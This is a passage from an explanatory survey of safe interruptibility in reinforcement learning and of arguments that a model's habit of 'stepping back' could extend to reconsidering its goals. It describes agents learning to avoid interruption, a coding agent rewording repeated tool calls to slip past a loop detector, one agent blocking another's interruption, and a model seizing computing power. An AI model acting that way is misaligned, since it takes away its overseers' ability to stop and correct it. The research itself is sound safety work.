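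Rainbow's result depended on code that made it learn from the move actually executed. When an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", Rainbow had to learn from "up". Otherwise, it would have recorded that moving left gets an agent stuck. A harness that blocks or replaces an agent's action during training also needs to record what was actually executed.

### What the proof assumes

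The guarantee for Q-learning holds only in the long run, and only if the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that can permanently delete a database, because the agent can't return to the state before the deletion. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can face any computable, deterministic environment, but nobody could build that agent.

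The agent has to keep exploring, and if the operator could always stop it at the same place, it would never learn what lies beyond. In the proof, the agent therefore ignores some presses of the button, and a smaller share of them as time goes on. Under one permitted schedule, the share ignored at step $t$ is $1/\log t$, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Under another, it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that state, or 1% after 10,000 visits. Ignoring 7% of presses would be dangerous if the button stops a robot at the edge of a cliff. However, these schedules suit the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and a real system could probably ignore far fewer.

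Orseau and Armstrong left open two questions that matter for language-model agents, one of which is how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hourly check-in. An agent with advance notice should save its work and finish what it safely can, without trying to prevent the check-in. They thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

The other is policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of learning a table of values. Xie and colleagues used this kind of reinforcement learning on terminal agents. Leike and colleagues write that policy gradient methods, the common form of policy search, are like Sarsa in that they are not safely interruptible as they stand, but a simple modification is sometimes enough to make them so.

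Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with a harness that ends any run after three identical tool calls and gives that run no reward. The model can get more reward by no longer looping, as the developer intends, or by wording each repeated call slightly differently so that the detector misses it. A safely interruptible learner would learn neither behavior from the interruption itself. It would have to learn from the task's own rewards that looping doesn't help complete the task.

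Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted runs out of the training data to avoid this problem is likely to introduce another bias. If the harness interrupts every loop and the developer discards every interrupted run, the training data will contain no examples of a loop ending badly.

### Later extensions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised the problem to any system that may replace an agent's chosen action with another. They found that some common algorithms ignore the replacements completely, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid those that lower their reward. Developers can consider this difference when choosing an algorithm.

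Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, address the second premise instead. While their agent is switched off, it keeps acting in a simulation and wrongly believes that it is still collecting reward, so it detects no loss of reward to learn from. This presumably works only while the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real task.

Learning rules that are safe for a single agent can fail when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it learns from the interruptions of Adam's car to follow too closely. Adam can then no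 longer brake, even when there is snow on the road.

Two sub-agents trained together might do something similar. For instance, one might keep the other halfway through a database update that no operator would risk stopping. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved if every agent sees what all the others did and uses a suitable learning rule. Agents that see only their own actions also need a signal that marks each interruption, so that they can discard the affected observations. The remaining data are proven to follow the same probabilities as if nobody had interrupted, whereas simply dropping interrupted runs comes with no such proof.

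All of this concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions, but an agent that plans well enough might resist interruption without having experienced any. Arbital's *Utility indifference* argues that a system will resist being switched off by default if it understands that this would leave its goals unfulfilled. Changing how the system learns from experience does not remove that reason to resist.

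### From noticing mistakes to reconsidering goals

The worry about internal repair also starts from planning. James Lucassen (2024) set it out in a forum post, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. The post's title refers to good behaviour that lasts only as long as the model does not examine its own values and try to resolve the conflicts between them. Lucassen believes that most current safety work aims for this kind of good behaviour, and that it is probably the right aim. The argument that it could break down has four premises:

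1. Long tasks require "stepping back", which means abandoning an approach that no longer looks promising and returning to the goal behind it. A system that never does this follows its first idea forever, and one that does it constantly never gets far with any idea.
2. The skill will spread widely, because it is useful at every level of every task. Within half a minute, a person may give up on a proof, go for a snack, stop fumbling for the light switch and fetch a phone to use as a torch.
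3. A model that has learned the skill well will step back whenever doing so would change its plan. If examining its values would lead it to stop following instructions, then following instructions is a plan of exactly this sort.
4. Examining its values would in fact change them a lot. Training gives a model many separate habits, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. These conflict in unusual cases, and resolving the conflicts could lead to conclusions that its makers never intended.

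Lucassen lists several reasons to doubt the argument. It needs all four premises, so if each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 41% chance. It also relies on intuitions about what intelligence requires, and Lucassen suspects that such intuitions have a poor record. People also seem to be a counterexample, since they step back easily from a failed search for a light switch but may spend years in a career without asking whether it serves their aims.

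A reader of the post replied that people step back mainly after failing, and that most people's life plans are too easy to fail often, while an AI doing difficult research would fail often, at every level. Lucassen recalled that failures in research had led to doubts about whether to do that research at all, and agreed that this weakened the comparison. The reader accepted the first three premises but found the fourth weak, because a need to resolve conflicting values may be a human trait that most other minds would lack.

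Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in a paper with the same title as the post, name two risk factors: unstable preferences and a tendency to step back whenever doing so would change the model's priorities. They present preliminary evaluations and acknowledge that problems of this general kind were not obvious in the language models of the time. Whether training a model to escape loops would strengthen either risk factor is a separate question.

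*DeLoop* offers weak evidence that such training may affect more than the behavior it targets, since a model trained against repeated calls also became much quicker to end the whole task. However, giving up on a task is still very different from abandoning a goal.

### How long a mistake goes unnoticed, by level

A reply under Lucassen's post, apparently by Lucassen, suggests a way to keep the useful part of the skill without the dangerous part. It defines MTTR(n) as the mean time a model takes to realise that it has made a mistake, where $n$ is how far up the plan the mistake lies:

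$$\text{MTTR}(n) = E[\,t_{\text{noticed}} - t_{\text{made}} \mid \text{mistake at level } n\,]$$

(Engineers normally use the same letters for "mean time to repair".) For a coding agent, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Part of the plan | What the agent would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test | It typed the wrong file name |
| 2 | Edit the date function | The bug is in another function |
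| 3 | Make the test pass | The test itself is wrong |
| 4 | Do what the user asked | It would choose another goal if it thought about it |

Under this proposal, developers would build artificial examples with an explicit plan and deliberate mistakes, and train the model to notice only the low-level mistakes quickly. They would treat quick noticing of high-level mistakes as a dangerous capability and not train for it. Internal repair would then deal with small mistakes, but large ones would need external interruption, because the agent would sometimes pursue a bad plan for a long time and someone would have to restart it.

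A study that measured MTTR(n) would also have to report the share of mistakes the agent never noticed, because an average over only the noticed ones would look too good. The reply also equates high-level mistakes with old ones, but the two can differ. Kimi-K3's failure to open a restaurant's order history, for example, was a low-level mistake that was old by the time it came to light. Training an agent to catch such errors sooner, as Hu and colleagues did, does not obviously involve its goals.

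### Whether the boundary would hold

One objection is that the agent would be much less useful. One reader called an inability to notice past mistakes "a heck of a disability" and expected the scheme to limit agents to moderately hard problems. The experiments with contradictory tests support this objection at level 3, because the agent had to question the aim of making the tests pass in order to report the contradiction. An agent that never questioned that aim would keep submitting useless repairs or cheat.

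Level 3 might still be safe to train if the model did not go on to level 4. Much of the disagreement is about whether training can keep a model at level 3. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and mattmacdermott debate whether a model that can carry out a six-month research project would also be inclined to break into a server when it ran short of computing power. mattmacdermott thinks it might not, because a model can know how to do something without ever considering it as an option if training teaches it to plan in some areas and not in others.

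Gillen replies that research consists largely of noticing that something is missing and finding a way to get it, so a model that has practised this on thousands of problems should do the same when it lacks computing power. Gillen expects the model to overcome trained-in habits for the same reason. For example, a model trained into a particular style of research might notice after some months that it never came up with certain kinds of ideas, and try to correct this. The two published their dialogue unfinished and without agreement.

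In the comments on *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant argued that the model could fail and reconsider any number of times, as long as it never did so above a certain level of its plan. Another answered that ordinary training could not be relied on to produce such a limit, because the limit would have to hold even after "6 months on an impossible problem", while it prevented the model from finding a solution.

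This objection is strongest for long projects. An agent that works for an hour under a step limit has much less time to reach the boundary. If it does start to question its instructions, its new conclusions exist only in its context, so a restart removes them unless the agent has saved them in notes that the next attempt will read.

Lucassen's post proposes a test of whether a block on certain thoughts would hold. A model has to factor 20 into primes while researchers prevent it from writing any non-prime factor, such as 10. If it still gets the right answer, perhaps by spelling out "ten", it has found a way around the block. The researchers would also check whether prolonged blocking makes the model worse at long tasks in general.

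### Prompting from outside

Developers could leave the skill untrained and have the harness ask the agent to reconsider when a monitor detects trouble. This avoids teaching the model a general habit of stepping back, and it lets the harness control how broadly the agent reconsiders. "Check whether the bug is in another function" is a much narrower request than "think about whether you should be doing this". Either message stays in the trajectory, where a person can read it.

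However, a prompt cannot remove an ability the model already has. A vague prompt after a long series of failures could start the same kind of reconsideration the proposal tries to prevent. A narrow prompt is safer in this respect, but someone has to know which part of the plan is wrong. A bare request to reconsider did little for the coding agents of Patel and colleagues.

The distinction between prompting and training also disappears if developers later train the model on the prompted runs. Hu and colleagues deliberately trained on successful prompted runs after removing the hints, so that the model would learn to notice hidden mistakes unprompted. A developer who wants the model to reconsider only when prompted from outside would have to keep runs with high-level prompts out of the training data.
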